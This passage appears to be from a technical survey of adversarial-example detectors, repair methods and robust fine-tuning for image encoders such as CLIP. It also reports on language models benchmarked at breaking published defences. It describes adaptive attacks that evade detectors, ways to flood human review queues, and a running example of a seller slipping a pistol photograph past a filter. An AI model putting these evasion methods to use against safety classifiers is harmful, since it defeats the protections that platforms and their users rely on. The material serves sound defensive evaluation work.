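| Unusual activity in the classifier's layers | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed picture | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | 100% |

The detector with the planted weakness had an AUROC of 0.994 against the fast gradient sign method, but it did no better than chance against an attack that took the detector into account. The result for the detector based on neighbouring pixels is less certain than the others, because Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild it and replaced one of its parts with a small neural network.

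*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes training the detector itself on adaptive attacks. Training alternates between searching for attacks on the current detector and updating the detector to catch them, just as when a classifier is trained on adversarial examples. The detector can only be as good as the attack used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found several defences that were less robust than ordinary training on adversarial examples because they had been trained on too weak an attack.

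### Automating the tests with language models

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic tool could replace an attack designed by hand for each defence. AutoAttack, one such tool, had only partly succeeded against two of the defences that they broke completely, and it cannot be applied directly to detectors. Language models that write and run their own code differ from such tools because they can read a defence and adjust the attack to it.

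*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models can attack defences. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of image defences from published research, and 24 simplified ones from a course for people learning to attack defences. The language model receives the code and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered pictures within a fixed budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on these falls below half its accuracy on the originals. Running the defence on the returned pictures shows whether the attack succeeded, so nobody has to judge the model's reasoning.

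In the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the published defences, breaking 11 of the 51. It could get only 31 into a form it could attack, and could compute gradients for only 22, so most of its failures had little to do with the quality of the defence. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

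The scores rose within months. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of models broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. These are 2025 models, and later ones would probably do better. Language models can also improve the attacks themselves, at least in the neighbouring field of attacks on language models. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) report in *Claudini* that a language-model system devised attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods.

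An attempt in the March version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. A provider can therefore afford an adaptive test every time it changes its detector, whereas before it might have hired a specialist once or not at all. The provider also has working code and knows how to run it, which removes the obstacle that stopped the models most often. If the model breaks the detector, the altered pictures prove it. A failed attack is inconclusive because the detector may be robust or the model may have got stuck on a software error, so a specialist still has to look. An attacker who has the detector's code would pay just as little per attempt.

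### Signs of an unreliable test

Suppose a provider publishes an encoder and a detector. The detector rounds each picture's features to coarse levels, measures their k-NN distance from a set of clean pictures and flags the picture if the distance is too large. The provider trained a sample head and reports 94% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255, against an attacker who knows everything. Several details of the test could show that this figure is too high. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents automatic checks for most of them.

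The attack may have taken too few steps. If the provider used ten steps of half a brightness level each, no pixel value could move by more than five levels, although the attack was allowed eight. Pintor and colleagues check whether the attack was still making progress in its last ten steps. One defence in their study had a reported robust accuracy of 48% after ten steps, and 0% after 100.

The gradients may also carry no information. The hypothetical detector rounds the features, so a tiny change to the picture usually leaves the rounded features unchanged. The gradient of the detector's score is then zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Random elements instead make the gradient change every time the attacker computes it. Pintor and colleagues look for gradients that are zero or missing, and for a loss that jumps when the picture barely changes. In one classifier, overconfident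 predictions had stalled the attack, and correcting for this reduced the classifier's measured robust accuracy from 95% to 1%. The tester would have to repeat the attack on the provider's detector with a smooth approximation in place of the rounding.

A test should include one run with an unlimited budget for changing the picture. The seller could then replace her pistol with a photograph of a teapot that passes both the classifier and the detector, so a working attack should always succeed. If the provider's attack still fails on four pictures out of ten, its search is faulty. Pintor and colleagues found this problem in the original tests of two detectors, along with attacks that had stopped too early. After they corrected the tests, robust accuracy fell from 77% to 1% for a component of Hu and colleagues' detector, and from 75% to 3% for the other detector. The check also flagged all six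 robust classifiers that they examined with parts of AutoAttack. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself show that a figure is wrong.

A threshold set from clean pictures alone does not depend on which attacks the provider happened to try. Suppose 99% of clean pictures have a distance below 0.35 and the provider's PGD examples have distances around 0.9. A threshold of 0.6 separates the two groups perfectly, but the provider could place it there only because it had seen those attacks, and an informed attacker then has to get below only 0.6 instead of 0.35. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, which here fixes the threshold at 0.35.

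Tramèr and colleagues expect an adaptive attack to do much better than one unaware of the detector, so an adaptive attack that does no better is another warning sign. Attack software can also fail to report successes. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD attacks in four widely used libraries returned the last image of the search, even when only an earlier one had fooled the model.

To apply these checks, a reader needs the attack's objective, its number of steps and its results at several budgets. The published adaptive tests of the response-profile detector, for example, leave out the objective. Passing every check does not prove that a detector is robust, because the checks find only known kinds of failure.

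### Whether full knowledge is realistic

It is arguably fair to give a test attacker the parameters of the marketplace's filter, even though few sellers will ever see them, because the test measures the defence and doesn't predict what typical attackers will do. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that full knowledge allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of robustness. A result from a less-informed attacker depends on both the strength of the detector and the difficulty of finding out about it, and that difficulty can disappear suddenly.

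*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) allows a defender to hold back a limited amount of information, but considers it unreasonable to assume that the method itself will stay secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) would grant every attacker at least knowledge of the model's architecture and training method, and the ability to query the model.

The 2017 results suggest that hiding only the parameters gives little protection. Attackers who knew the design of the first detector in the table, and had trained their own copy on different data, succeeded 98% of the time with changes 4% larger than they would have needed if there were no detector. Against the density detector, an attacker with 5% of the training pictures did as well as one with full knowledge, while the defender used the other 95%. These tests used small pictures, and the attacker's data came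 from the same collection as the defender's. A seller would have to gather her own listing photographs, which is easy, but she might not know which ones the marketplace prohibits.

Hiding the detector's existence and design could help more, since the detectors based on inner layers and on random switching caught most pictures from attackers who didn't know about them. But once the marketplace starts rejecting pictures that fool the seller's copy of the classifier, the seller has reason to suspect a detector, and she can guess that it uses one of a handful of published designs.

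There is more disagreement about whether to count the effort an attack takes. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* argues for counting an attack's computing effort and complexity, since both constrain real attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* rejects artificial limits on computing, and points out that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Both positions are reasonable at different scales. Ten seconds will not deter anyone, whereas a month of a specialist's time would deter most people who want to sell one pistol. But if a language model can do the specialist's work for a few dollars, a defence that relies on expertise being expensive will lose much of its value.

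A private detector can therefore be worth running for a time. The marketplace can estimate its present value from tests with unaware attackers, but should expect that value to fall towards the full-knowledge figure as sellers learn about the detector. A detector that the provider publishes with its encoder starts at that figure, because sellers can download both. A marketplace that uses the published detector could add a private one and replace it when sellers begin to get past it. The replacement should use a different design, because an attacker could use their own copy of the old design to defeat a retrained version, much as attackers defeated the 2017 detectors.

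## What is done with an input after it is flagged

A service can reject a flagged input, pass it to a person or a slower model, or try to remove the adversarial change and classify the result. It can also apply this last step to every input, without using a detector. How much harm a detector's mistakes do depends on how the service responds to flagged inputs.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed attack |
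|---|---|---|
| Reject | an honest user is turned away | the wrong answer stands |
| Pass to a person or slower model | delay and the price of a second look | the wrong answer stands |
| Repair flagged inputs | the repair may spoil a correct answer | the wrong answer stands |
| Repair every input | no alarms, but any clean input may be spoiled | no detector to miss it, but the repair may fail |

### Rejecting the input

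Rejecting a flagged input takes almost no computation, and the service doesn't have to work out what the picture really shows. However, false alarms block honest users. A seller can take another photograph, but if her camera or background set off the alarm, the next one may be rejected too.

Refusing a flagged input can also reveal the detector to an attacker if the refusal message differs from the one for prohibited goods. The marketplace can avoid this by sending the same message in both cases, since it publishes neither photograph. A medical service that returns a diagnosis can't hide a refusal this way, because the user would notice that the diagnosis is missing.

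### Passing it to a person or a slower model

A moderator who looks at the altered photograph still sees a pistol, because the change is too faint to affect a person's judgement. Human review is therefore the most reliable response to small perturbations, but also the slowest. The marketplace can shorten the queue by sending moderators only the flagged pictures that the filter has labelled "allowed", since a seller of pistols gains nothing from the other label.

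Sending a flagged picture to a slower model costs less than sending it to a moderator, but the picture may fool that model as well. If the first and second models both use the encoder that the seller downloaded, her change to the picture alters the features in both. The second model should therefore use a different encoder, although Zhou and colleagues found that perturbations sometimes transfer between encoders.

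### Compression, autoencoders and diffusion

Purification means altering an input before classification to remove an adversarial perturbation. Early methods did this by discarding detail. JPEG compression stores fine texture coarsely, which erases part of the perturbation. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it, losing any detail the code cannot hold. These methods worked against attackers who did not account for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes an attack that defeated several such transformations. The attack applies the transformation to the picture as usual but computes the gradient as if the transformation had no effect.

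Diffusion purification rebuilds the picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It first adds noise:

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · η

Here η is random noise, and a smaller a means more of it. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1 and a = 0.9, the picture keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 brightness levels, enough to mask a perturbation of eight levels. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and fills in plausible detail based on its training. Some of the perturbation survives if there is too little noise, but with too much, the model may turn the pistol into a power drill.

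*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to the best classifiers trained on adversarial examples. But this defence is hard to attack because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps and changes with the random noise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) computed gradients through a shorter version of the process and averaged them over repeated runs. With this attack, robust accuracy for the same kind of classifier fell to about 47%. The purifier still helps, but much of its apparent advantage came from testing it with an attack that estimated the gradients poorly.

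### Counterattacks on the picture

CLIP can classify a picture without further training by choosing the caption, such as "a photo of a dog", whose features are closest to the picture's. Recent repair methods for CLIP do not need a separate image generator. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) repair the picture with projected gradient descent (PGD), the same method that attackers use.

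Their method, test-time counterattacks (TTC), relies on an oddity of attacked pictures. Faint random noise moves the features of a clean picture more than those of a picture altered with PGD, which Xing and colleagues call false stability. They suggest that PGD has already pushed the picture along the directions to which the encoder responds most strongly, and that random noise has little effect in those directions. The method has four steps:

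1. Add random noise of up to four brightness levels and measure how far the features move.
2. If they move by at least 20% of their length, treat the picture as clean and classify it with the noise still on it.
3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that push the features as far as possible from where they were, within a budget of 4/255.
4. Average the starting noise and the results of the two steps, with weights of about 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%, and classify the picture with this change added.

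The repair moves a picture's features away from their current position, without information about where the correct features lie. It relies on the assumption that an attacked picture's features are in an unusual position and that moving them away from it usually helps.

Across 16 datasets, with an attack budget of 1/255, the repair raised CLIP's robust accuracy from 2.70% to 39.17%. Average benign accuracy fell only from 61.51% to 59.75%, but the change varied widely between datasets. It fell by 10.3 points on ImageNet and rose by 10.65 points on a set of satellite photographs, where random noise alone produced the same gain. Without the satellite set, the average loss would be about 2.6 points. With an attack budget of 4/255 and five PGD steps in the repair, robust accuracy was 20.63% and benign accuracy was 55.99%.

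The attackers in these tests had CLIP's weights but did not know about the repair. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can circumvent defences of this kind. The second step is an obvious target, because an attacker who finds a picture that fools CLIP and has ordinary stability will face only random noise, which on its own gave a robust accuracy of 3.86%. Tramèr and colleagues used this type of search to defeat the noise-based detector of Roth and colleagues.

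### Changing the prompt or lowering the energy

R-TPT, which Sheng and colleagues published in 2025, adjusts the text prompt instead of the picture. It makes several altered copies of the picture, then tunes the numbers that represent the prompt so that CLIP's prediction for each copy becomes more confident. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to those that seem reliable.

In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared R-TPT with their own defence on 16 datasets. R-TPT's benign accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 63.6% for undefended CLIP, and its robust accuracy at 1/255 was 51.2%. It took about 176 milliseconds per picture on a consumer graphics card, while CLIP alone took 3.4. At that speed, the marketplace would need almost five hours of computing a day for its 100,000 photographs. R-TPT also requires a classifier that matches pictures to captions. An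 organisation that has trained its own head on CLIP's image features cannot use it, because there is no prompt to tune.

ET3, a 2026 defence by Mirza and colleagues, changes the image to lower its energy, a score computed from the model's outputs that tends to be low for familiar inputs. It takes only about 23 milliseconds, but in tests by Wang and colleagues its accuracy was 58.0% on benign images and 19.6% on adversarial ones.

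Under a stronger attack, a 50-step version of one of AutoAttack's methods at 4/255, R-TPT kept between 23.2% and 42.8% robust accuracy across four groups of datasets. Neither TTC nor ET3 kept more than 0.6% in any group, even though the attack still took no account of the defences.

### Correcting the features

If a defence always makes the same correction, it may do too little against a strong attack and too much to a clean picture. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, therefore estimate how much correction each picture needs. Their method builds on AOM, a 2025 defence that averages the features of several noisy copies and moves the original features towards that average and slightly beyond it. ReACT-CLIP works as follows:

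1. Add weak noise to the picture, then stronger noise, and measure how far the features move each time. Call the distances d₁ and d₂.
2. Compute r = (d₂ − d₁)/d₁. Attacked pictures tend to have a high r because they are falsely stable under weak noise only.
3. Set the noise for the correction to σ = 0.03 + 0.042r.
4. Average the features of ten copies with this much noise. If z is the original list of features and a the average, the corrected features are z + 2(a − z).
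5. Compare CLIP's category probabilities for the picture and a slightly altered copy. Add their disagreement to r, and use the correction only if the total is at least 0.7.

If the features of a clean photograph move by 0.50 and 0.60, r is 0.2 and σ is about 0.04. If the features of an attacked photograph move by 0.10 and 0.40, r is 3 and σ is about 0.16. A feature that has a value of 1.0 in the attacked photograph and averages 0.6 in that photograph's noisy copies ends up at 0.2.

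ReACT-CLIP's benign accuracy on 12 datasets was 65.38%, compared with 66.52% for CLIP alone. Its robust accuracy was 58.47% at 1/255 and stayed close to 60% up to 16/255. The method runs the encoder 14 times per picture but computes no gradients. The check in its fifth step wrongly flagged 4.56% of the clean pictures that CLIP classified correctly. The rate ranged from 0.5% on one set of everyday objects to 12.6% on pet breeds.

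Malik and colleagues tested only attackers who did not know about the defence, and their results suggest that an informed attacker would do better. Robust accuracy rose from 58.47% at an attack budget of 1/255 to 61.04% at 4/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attacker who may change each pixel by four levels may also change it by only one. On CIFAR-10, the reported robust accuracy at 16/255 is 78.05%, higher than the 73.71% that RobustBench's top classifier reaches at 8/255. Larger attacks apparently leave clearer traces for the correction to reverse, and an attacker who knew this would avoid leaving them.

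### A backdoor that the defender plants

Backdoor as Probe uses a backdoor, normally an attacker's tool, to make attacks visible inside the encoder. Wang and colleagues take 1,000 ImageNet pictures and their PGD versions, and compute the average difference between the two at the input to one layer. They keep the part of this difference that lies in directions clean pictures hardly use, and call it the trigger t. They also choose an output direction y that clean pictures hardly use, derived from a caption such as "a white teapot". Then they edit the layer's weights W:

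W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

For a layer input h, the edit adds y multiplied by (t · h)/‖t‖² to the layer's output. If this factor is 0.02 for a clean picture and 0.6 for an attacked one, the edit moves the output thirty times as far along y for the attacked picture. The defence flags a picture when the output's component along y exceeds a fixed threshold.

The repair applies only to flagged images. Two PGD steps move the features away from their current position, much as in TTC, and a third step moves them towards directions typical of clean images. Most of the benefit comes from the first two steps, without which robust accuracy was 22.3% instead of 52.3%. Those two steps also lowered benign accuracy from 62.3% to 61.1%, so the detector must have flagged at least 1.2% of the clean images.

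Repairing only flagged pictures saves time. A clean picture took 3.75 milliseconds on average, and an attacked one took 57.37 milliseconds. The defence did not transfer well to a model that writes captions. It raised a caption-quality score from 21.1 to 24.6 under one attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 under another, both with a budget of 16/255. On this scale, the undefended model's captions of clean pictures scored 100.

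Wang and colleagues tested an informed attacker, who tried to fool the edited model while keeping the output along y below the threshold. On ImageNet at 1/255, this attack reduced robust accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. When they gave evasion ten times as much weight, accuracy rose to 34.7%, which suggests that too much of the attack's optimization went to evading the detector. The attack also did not account for the repair. An attacker who computed gradients through the repair, and who avoided wasted effort the way Bryniarski and colleagues do, could probably reduce accuracy below 27.2%. Bryniarski and colleagues had already defeated an earlier detector based on a planted weakness.

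### Comparing the defences for CLIP

| Defence | What it changes | Benign accuracy (CLIP alone) | Robust accuracy at 1/255, attacker unaware | Running time per picture | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | image | 59.75% (61.51%) | 39.17% | about 34 ms | main tests assume an unaware attacker |
| R-TPT | prompt | 63.3% (63.6%) | 51.2% | about 176 ms | reported tests assume an unaware attacker |
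| ReACT-CLIP | features | 65.38% (66.52%) | 58.47% | 14 encoder runs | not tested |
| Backdoor as Probe | one layer, then flagged images | 61.1% (63.6%) | 52.3% | 4 ms clean, 57 ms attacked | 27.2% on ImageNet, down from 39.6% |
| ET3 | image | 58.0% (63.6%) | 19.6% | about 23 ms | not in the tests by Wang and colleagues |

The rows come from different encoders and datasets, so small differences between them mean little. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, TTC's robust accuracy was 39.17% in the paper that introduced it, 32.35% in tests by Malik and colleagues and 24.5% in tests by Wang and colleagues. This budget allows each pixel value to change by only one brightness level, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

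Part of the variation may come from what Malik and colleagues call label leakage. Suppose CLIP mistakes a clean photograph of a cat for a dog. PGD still pushes the picture away from "cat", because that is the correct label. A defence that reverses the push can overshoot and land on "cat", and is then counted as restoring an answer that CLIP never gave. When Malik and colleagues applied such a correction to misclassified clean pictures, hardly any became correct, but tens of thousands did when they attacked the same pictures first. The effect raised the apparent robust accuracy of one published defence, Defend-CLIP, by 3.7 points at 1/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255.

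Malik and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking only pictures that CLIP classifies correctly. It may have affected the results of Wang and colleagues. In two datasets, their defence was more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, so a real attacker would have caused more errors by leaving the pictures unaltered. For aircraft models, accuracy was 22.4% on attacked pictures and 20.7% on clean ones.

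These methods resemble what some researchers call plug-in defenders, components that an organisation adds to a deployed model without retraining it. TTC uses only the image encoder's features, so one repaired picture could work for every head on a frozen encoder. Backdoor as Probe also works without the head, but every head then has to use an edited encoder. ReACT-CLIP's check needs category probabilities, so each head would need its own check. However, the classification tests all relied on CLIP's captions, and a head that an organisation has trained itself may respond differently to repaired features.

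### Repairing everything or only what is flagged

Suppose a repair method lowers the marketplace's accuracy on clean photographs by two percentage points. Of its 100,000 daily photographs, 99,900 are clean, so repairing every photograph causes about 2,000 extra mistakes a day. If the marketplace repairs only what a detector flags, at a 5% false positive rate, accuracy on clean photographs falls by about 0.1 point, or 100 mistakes a day. This estimate assumes that the repair is no more likely to spoil flagged photographs than others. Flagged photographs may be unusually fragile, in which case accuracy would fall further.

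The saving comes at the price of missed attacks. Suppose the repair restores the right answer for 60% of attacked pictures:

| Policy | Extra mistakes on clean pictures | Successful attacks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 100 |
| Repair everything | about 2,000 | 40 |
| Repair flagged pictures, detector catches 95% | about 100 | 43 |
| Repair flagged pictures, detector catches 40% | about 100 | 76 |

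With the better detector, selective repair lets through three more attacks than repairing everything, but avoids about 1,900 mistakes. Repairing everything makes sense only if one successful attack does more harm than about 630 ordinary mistakes. If sellers learn to evade the detector and it catches only 40% of attacks, the break-even point falls to about 53. The marketplace might well consider one pistol on sale worse than 53 wrongly blocked teapots, so repairing everything could become the better policy even if the repair itself stays the same.

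Tests by Malik and colleagues allow a real version of this comparison. In these tests, AOM corrects every picture, and Defend-CLIP applies the same correction only to pictures it flags. Correcting every picture lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 66.52% to 50.60%, a loss of 15.9 points. Defend-CLIP flagged about 26% of clean pictures, so its expected loss was about 26% of that, or 4.1 points, and its measured loss was 3.8. At a perturbation size of 1/255, its robust accuracy was 47.42%, compared with 55.86% for AOM. Here, too, the attackers did not try to evade the check.

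### Attacks that aim for a refusal

An attacker who cannot change a label may still get legitimate inputs refused, because detectors can be easy to set off. Chen and colleagues found this with handwritten digits.

A seller at the marketplace cannot alter her competitors' uploads, but she may be able to get them refused. Many shops list goods with photographs from the same wholesaler. If she posts slightly altered copies where other sellers will find them, the marketplace refuses the upload of any seller who uses one. If the marketplace compares uploads across accounts, as Blacklight does, she could also copy photographs from a competitor's website and upload them first, so that the competitor's genuine listings look like repeated queries.

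If flagged inputs go to human reviewers, an attacker can overload the review queue. Moderators who spend a minute on each picture would need 167 hours to clear 10,000 pictures designed to raise alarms, and a real attack among them may wait or get only a hurried look. Selective repair has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because flagged pictures take longer to process than clean ones, about 15 times as long with Backdoor as Probe.

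Limiting each account's share of the review queue makes the queue harder to flood. Letting a picture through when a near copy has already passed human review would protect some competitors' listings, but this exception needs care because an adversarial picture is itself a near copy of a harmless-looking one.

### Road signs and marketplace listings

A car that reads road signs cannot wait for a moderator to check a doubtful picture. At 50 kilometres an hour, it travels about 0.8 metres in the 57 milliseconds that Backdoor as Probe takes for an attacked picture, and 2.4 metres in the 176 milliseconds that R-TPT takes. Both times are for a powerful desktop graphics card. Repair may be fast enough, but the methods above were designed for faint changes across a whole picture, and an attacker is more likely to put a sticker on the sign.

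Rejecting a flagged input is dangerous if a self-driving car treats a rejected sign as no sign at all. A sticker that makes the detector reject a stop sign would then do as much harm as one that makes the model misclassify it. The car should instead treat the sign as unknown, slow down gradually, and rely on its map and on camera images from a moment earlier. If it braked hard at every alarm, the sticker could cause a rear-end collision.

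The marketplace can hold flagged pictures that the filter has labelled "allowed" until a moderator reviews them, because publishing a photograph an hour late does little harm and a moderator can recognise a pistol that the filter has missed. Moderators can first review the pictures whose label changes to "prohibited" after repair. A bad repair then delays an honest seller's listing but does not block the sale, and an attacker who defeats the repair still has to get past a moderator.

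## Making a shared encoder robust through fine-tuning

Most detectors and repair methods leave a shared encoder as sensitive to small input changes as it was when published. Adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder less sensitive by training it further on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The downstream model can then answer correctly under attack without detecting the attack. This usually lowers benign accuracy, and either the publisher or each user has to pay for the training.

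### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial fine-tuning starts from the published weights and solves a harder problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximization finds the most harmful change to each image, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes the usual procedure for CLIP, which alternates between generating adversarial images against the current weights and updating the weights on those images. If each attack takes ten PGD steps, this requires roughly eleven times as much compute as ordinary training.

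Adversarial training tends to lower benign accuracy because some evidence that helps on clean photographs is easy for an attacker to change. Suppose a model that relies on texture identifies 95% of the marketplace's clean photographs correctly but none under attack, because the attacker can always reverse the texture evidence within the budget. A model that relies on outlines, which the attacker cannot change, scores 88% on both. Adversarial training favours the second model, despite its lower accuracy on clean photographs.

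Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example of this loss on STL-10 in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*. They used an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, which learns without labels to give altered copies of a picture similar features. Benign accuracy was 62.81% with ordinary training and 50.79% with TRADES, a form of adversarial training designed to limit the loss.

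Training only the head on adversarial examples takes less compute but does not help much, because the perturbation has already changed the features the head receives. When Zhou, Li and colleagues tried it on traffic signs, Ban and Dong's attack and AdvEncoder still succeeded on more than half of the pictures on average.

### Robust CLIP encoders

A publisher can do the fine-tuning once and release a robust encoder for everyone. Mao and colleagues did this for CLIP in 2022 with TeCoA, which trains the image encoder to match adversarial images with their correct captions. TeCoA needs a labelled dataset to stand in for users' tasks. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* argues that this training departs too far from CLIP's pre-training, which weakens the encoder and limits how well its robustness carries over to other tasks.

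FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, E₀, and trains the new one to reproduce its features even under attack:

minimise over θ the average of [ max ‖E_θ(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖² over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

If fine-tuning keeps an encoder's features close to the original ones, users can keep the heads they have already trained. Suppose a linear head scores "prohibited" 2 points above "allowed" on a photograph's original features, and the difference between the two categories' weight vectors has length 4. Moving the features by a distance d changes the 2-point gap by at most 4d, so the answer stays the same as long as the new features are less than 0.5 from the original ones. *Robust CLIP* reports that replacing the CLIP encoder in larger vision-language models with its fine-tuned version made those models robust to altered images, but not to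 attacks through text.

Later methods change what the encoder has to preserve or which attacks it trains on:

- *Sim-CLIP* (2024) replaces distance with cosine similarity. Both (6, 8) and (3, −1) are at distance 5 from (3, 4), but their cosine similarities to it are 1 and 0.32. A head that depends on the length of the feature list as well as its direction may still need retraining.
- Khodabandeh and colleagues, in *LORE* (2025), limit how far features may drift during training, to protect benign accuracy.
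- *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that adversarial examples made against one caption, such as "A photo of a dog", may fail when richer descriptions replace it. It therefore trains on examples made against several descriptions at once.
- *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average gain in robustness of 6.4% over FARE, in tests on ImageNet and 14 other datasets.

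The 2026 comparison with FARE used 20-step PGD, with a perturbation budget of only 1/255 in its main test. A stronger attack such as AutoAttack might lower both methods' scores. The publisher of a robust encoder should also test it against an attacker who has the fine-tuned weights.

### Gen-AF

A user can instead fine-tune the encoder for one particular task. Gen-AF, the method of Zhou, Li and colleagues, does this in two stages. It first trains the whole model on adversarial examples, with a learning rate 50 times smaller for the encoder than for the head, so that the encoder keeps what it learned in pre-training. An extra loss term keeps the distances between pictures in feature space similar with and without the attack. In the second stage, Gen-AF measures how much each layer contributes to robustness, freezes all but the 20% that contribute least, and trains those on clean pictures.

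The encoder's learning rate strongly affects benign accuracy. In one test, benign accuracy after the first stage was 77.84% with the small rate and 24.51% with a rate 100 times larger. The second stage raised benign accuracy from 77.84% to 82.14% and robust accuracy against AdvEncoder from 75.92% to 77.49%.

Lei and colleagues describe a worse trade-off. They write that Gen-AF raises robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowers benign accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The two benign figures actually belong to different encoders. Both encoders used SimCLR and both results are for STL-10, but one encoder was pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet:

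| Pre-training data | Benign accuracy, ordinary training | Benign accuracy, Gen-AF |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.99% | 82.14% |
| ImageNet | 62.81% | 68.69% |

Benign accuracy therefore rose in both cases. The tables in Zhou, Li and colleagues' paper do not confirm the starting figure of 35.58% either, because they give attack success rates for undefended models, not robust accuracy.

Gen-AF does lower benign accuracy in other cases. With an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 by another method, BYOL, accuracy on STL-10 fell from 83.23% to 60.62%. When CIFAR-10 was both the pre-training and the downstream dataset, all ten encoders lost accuracy, and their average fell from 93.1% to 85.5%. But on a set of animal pictures, the same ten encoders' average rose from 80.0% to 91.4%. The published encoders probably suited the animal pictures less well, so adapting them to the task raised accuracy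 more than the adversarial training lowered it.

### Three encoders and a weighted vote

ZePAD, the three-encoder defence that Lei and colleagues published in February 2026, aims to add robustness without any loss of benign accuracy. It works as follows:

1. Take two public encoders that were pre-trained by different methods, and fine-tune both on adversarial examples. The loss includes a term much like Gen-AF's for preserving distances between pictures.
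2. Train a third encoder locally, using only clean pictures.
3. Freeze all three encoders and train a separate head on each, which gives three branches.
4. Average the branches' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

If m is the highest probability that a branch gives to any category, the branch's vote has the strength

c = m · exp(3(m − 0.5))

and its weight is c divided by the sum of c over the three branches. For m = 0.9, c is 2.99, and for m = 0.6 it is 0.81. If the branches have m = 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their weights are therefore about 65%, 17.5% and 17.5%. Weights proportional to m alone would be 43%, 28.5% and 28.5%.

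Lei and colleagues expect the local branch to be the most confident on clean pictures and the adversarially tuned branches to be more confident on attacked ones. The vote can go wrong if an attack breaks this pattern. If one branch gives "allowed" a probability of 90% and the other two each give "prohibited" 60%, the combined probability of "allowed" is 72%. The marketplace then publishes the photograph of a pistol, although two of the three branches classified it as prohibited.

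The theoretical argument for the expected pattern depends on a network's confidence matching the true probabilities in its training data. The local branch's training data contained no adversarial pictures, so the argument gives little basis for predicting its confidence on them. The voting formula also matters less than its prominence suggests. In a test with five encoders, the weighted vote had 77.74% robust accuracy and 93.56% benign accuracy, compared with 75.84% and 93.69% for a plain average.

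The main experiments covered eleven pre-training methods and six datasets, with AdvEncoder as the attack and a budget of 10/255. The table gives averages over eleven encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, with changes in percentage points:

| Downstream task | Benign accuracy, baseline | Benign accuracy, ZePAD | Change | Robust accuracy, baseline | Robust accuracy, ZePAD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
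| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.57% | +0.2 | 22.41% | 78.27% | +55.9 |
| STL-10 | 82.63% | 82.51% | −0.1 | 52.03% | 73.13% | +21.1 |
| Animals | 88.52% | 98.14% | +9.6 | 54.22% | 88.46% | +34.2 |
| Traffic signs | 79.18% | 94.51% | +15.3 | 17.22% | 74.93% | +57.7 |
| 20 ImageNet categories | 63.09% | 73.41% | +10.3 | 33.15% | 62.48% | +29.3 |
| House numbers | 66.41% | 94.59% | +28.2 | 13.11% | 86.97% | +73.9 |

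### Where the benign gain comes from

Most of the gain in benign accuracy probably comes from the local encoder. In Lei and colleagues' test on animal pictures, removing it erased the whole gain, lowering benign accuracy from 91.66% to 84.51%, half a point below the undefended baseline.

The main results fit this explanation. ZePAD gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10, which the public encoders had already learned in pre-training, and gained most on house numbers, which look quite different. The baseline appears to be a head on an unchanged public encoder, and any organisation could improve on that by training an encoder on its own house numbers. A fairer test would compare ZePAD with the local encoder alone and with a public encoder fully fine-tuned on clean pictures, but Lei and colleagues report neither comparison.

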